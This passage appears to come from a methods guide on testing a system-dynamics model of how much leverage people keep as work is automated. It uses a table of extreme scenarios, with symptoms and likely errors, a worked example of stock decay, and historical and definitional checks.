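Start by finding the formula for leverage, its unit, and the people it covers. Then run the model under extreme conditions, where errors are easier to see:

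| Try this | Symptom | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | Leverage never falls | The model counts votes or skills without asking whether anyone obeys the vote or needs the skill |
| Run the model for a century | Leverage falls below zero | A stock loses a fixed amount each year, however little is left |
| Tax machines and pay people to do nothing | Leverage rises | The model counts spending that the state pays for |
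| Make every worker a serf | Leverage stays high | The model counts scarcity without organization or rights |
| Replace all workers overnight | Leverage takes decades to fall | The modeler has treated an auxiliary variable as a stock |
| Reverse automation | Leverage never recovers | The stock has no inflow |
| Have everyone stop work | Losses exceed total output | The model counts wages, taxes and spending separately |
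| Give ten people all the gains | Leverage rises | The model adds everyone together |
| Increase public opposition | Automation continues at the same speed | The model has no balancing loop |

A stock that falls below zero is usually the easiest of these problems to fix. If a union has 100,000 members and the model removes 5,000 a year, the modeled union has minus 5,000 members after 21 years. If the model instead removes 5 percent of the remaining members each year, about 34,000 are left after the same period. Net tax contributions don't need this fix, since they can be negative in reality.

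Some symptoms can have a good explanation. Payments that don't require work could raise leverage if people save the money and use it to strike for longer, but the model should then show larger savings and employers who still need the strikers. A modeler may also make a loss permanent on purpose, if there is evidence for it.

Next, the modeler can give the model the conditions of sixteenth-century Poland, which had almost no automation, scarce labor, organized landlords, and peasants without votes. If the model predicts that the peasants will soon be free, it relies too much on scarcity. Finally, the modeler can run the model again with a different definition of leverage. If the date at which people lose control moves by decades, that date depends more on the definition than on anything the modeler has observed.
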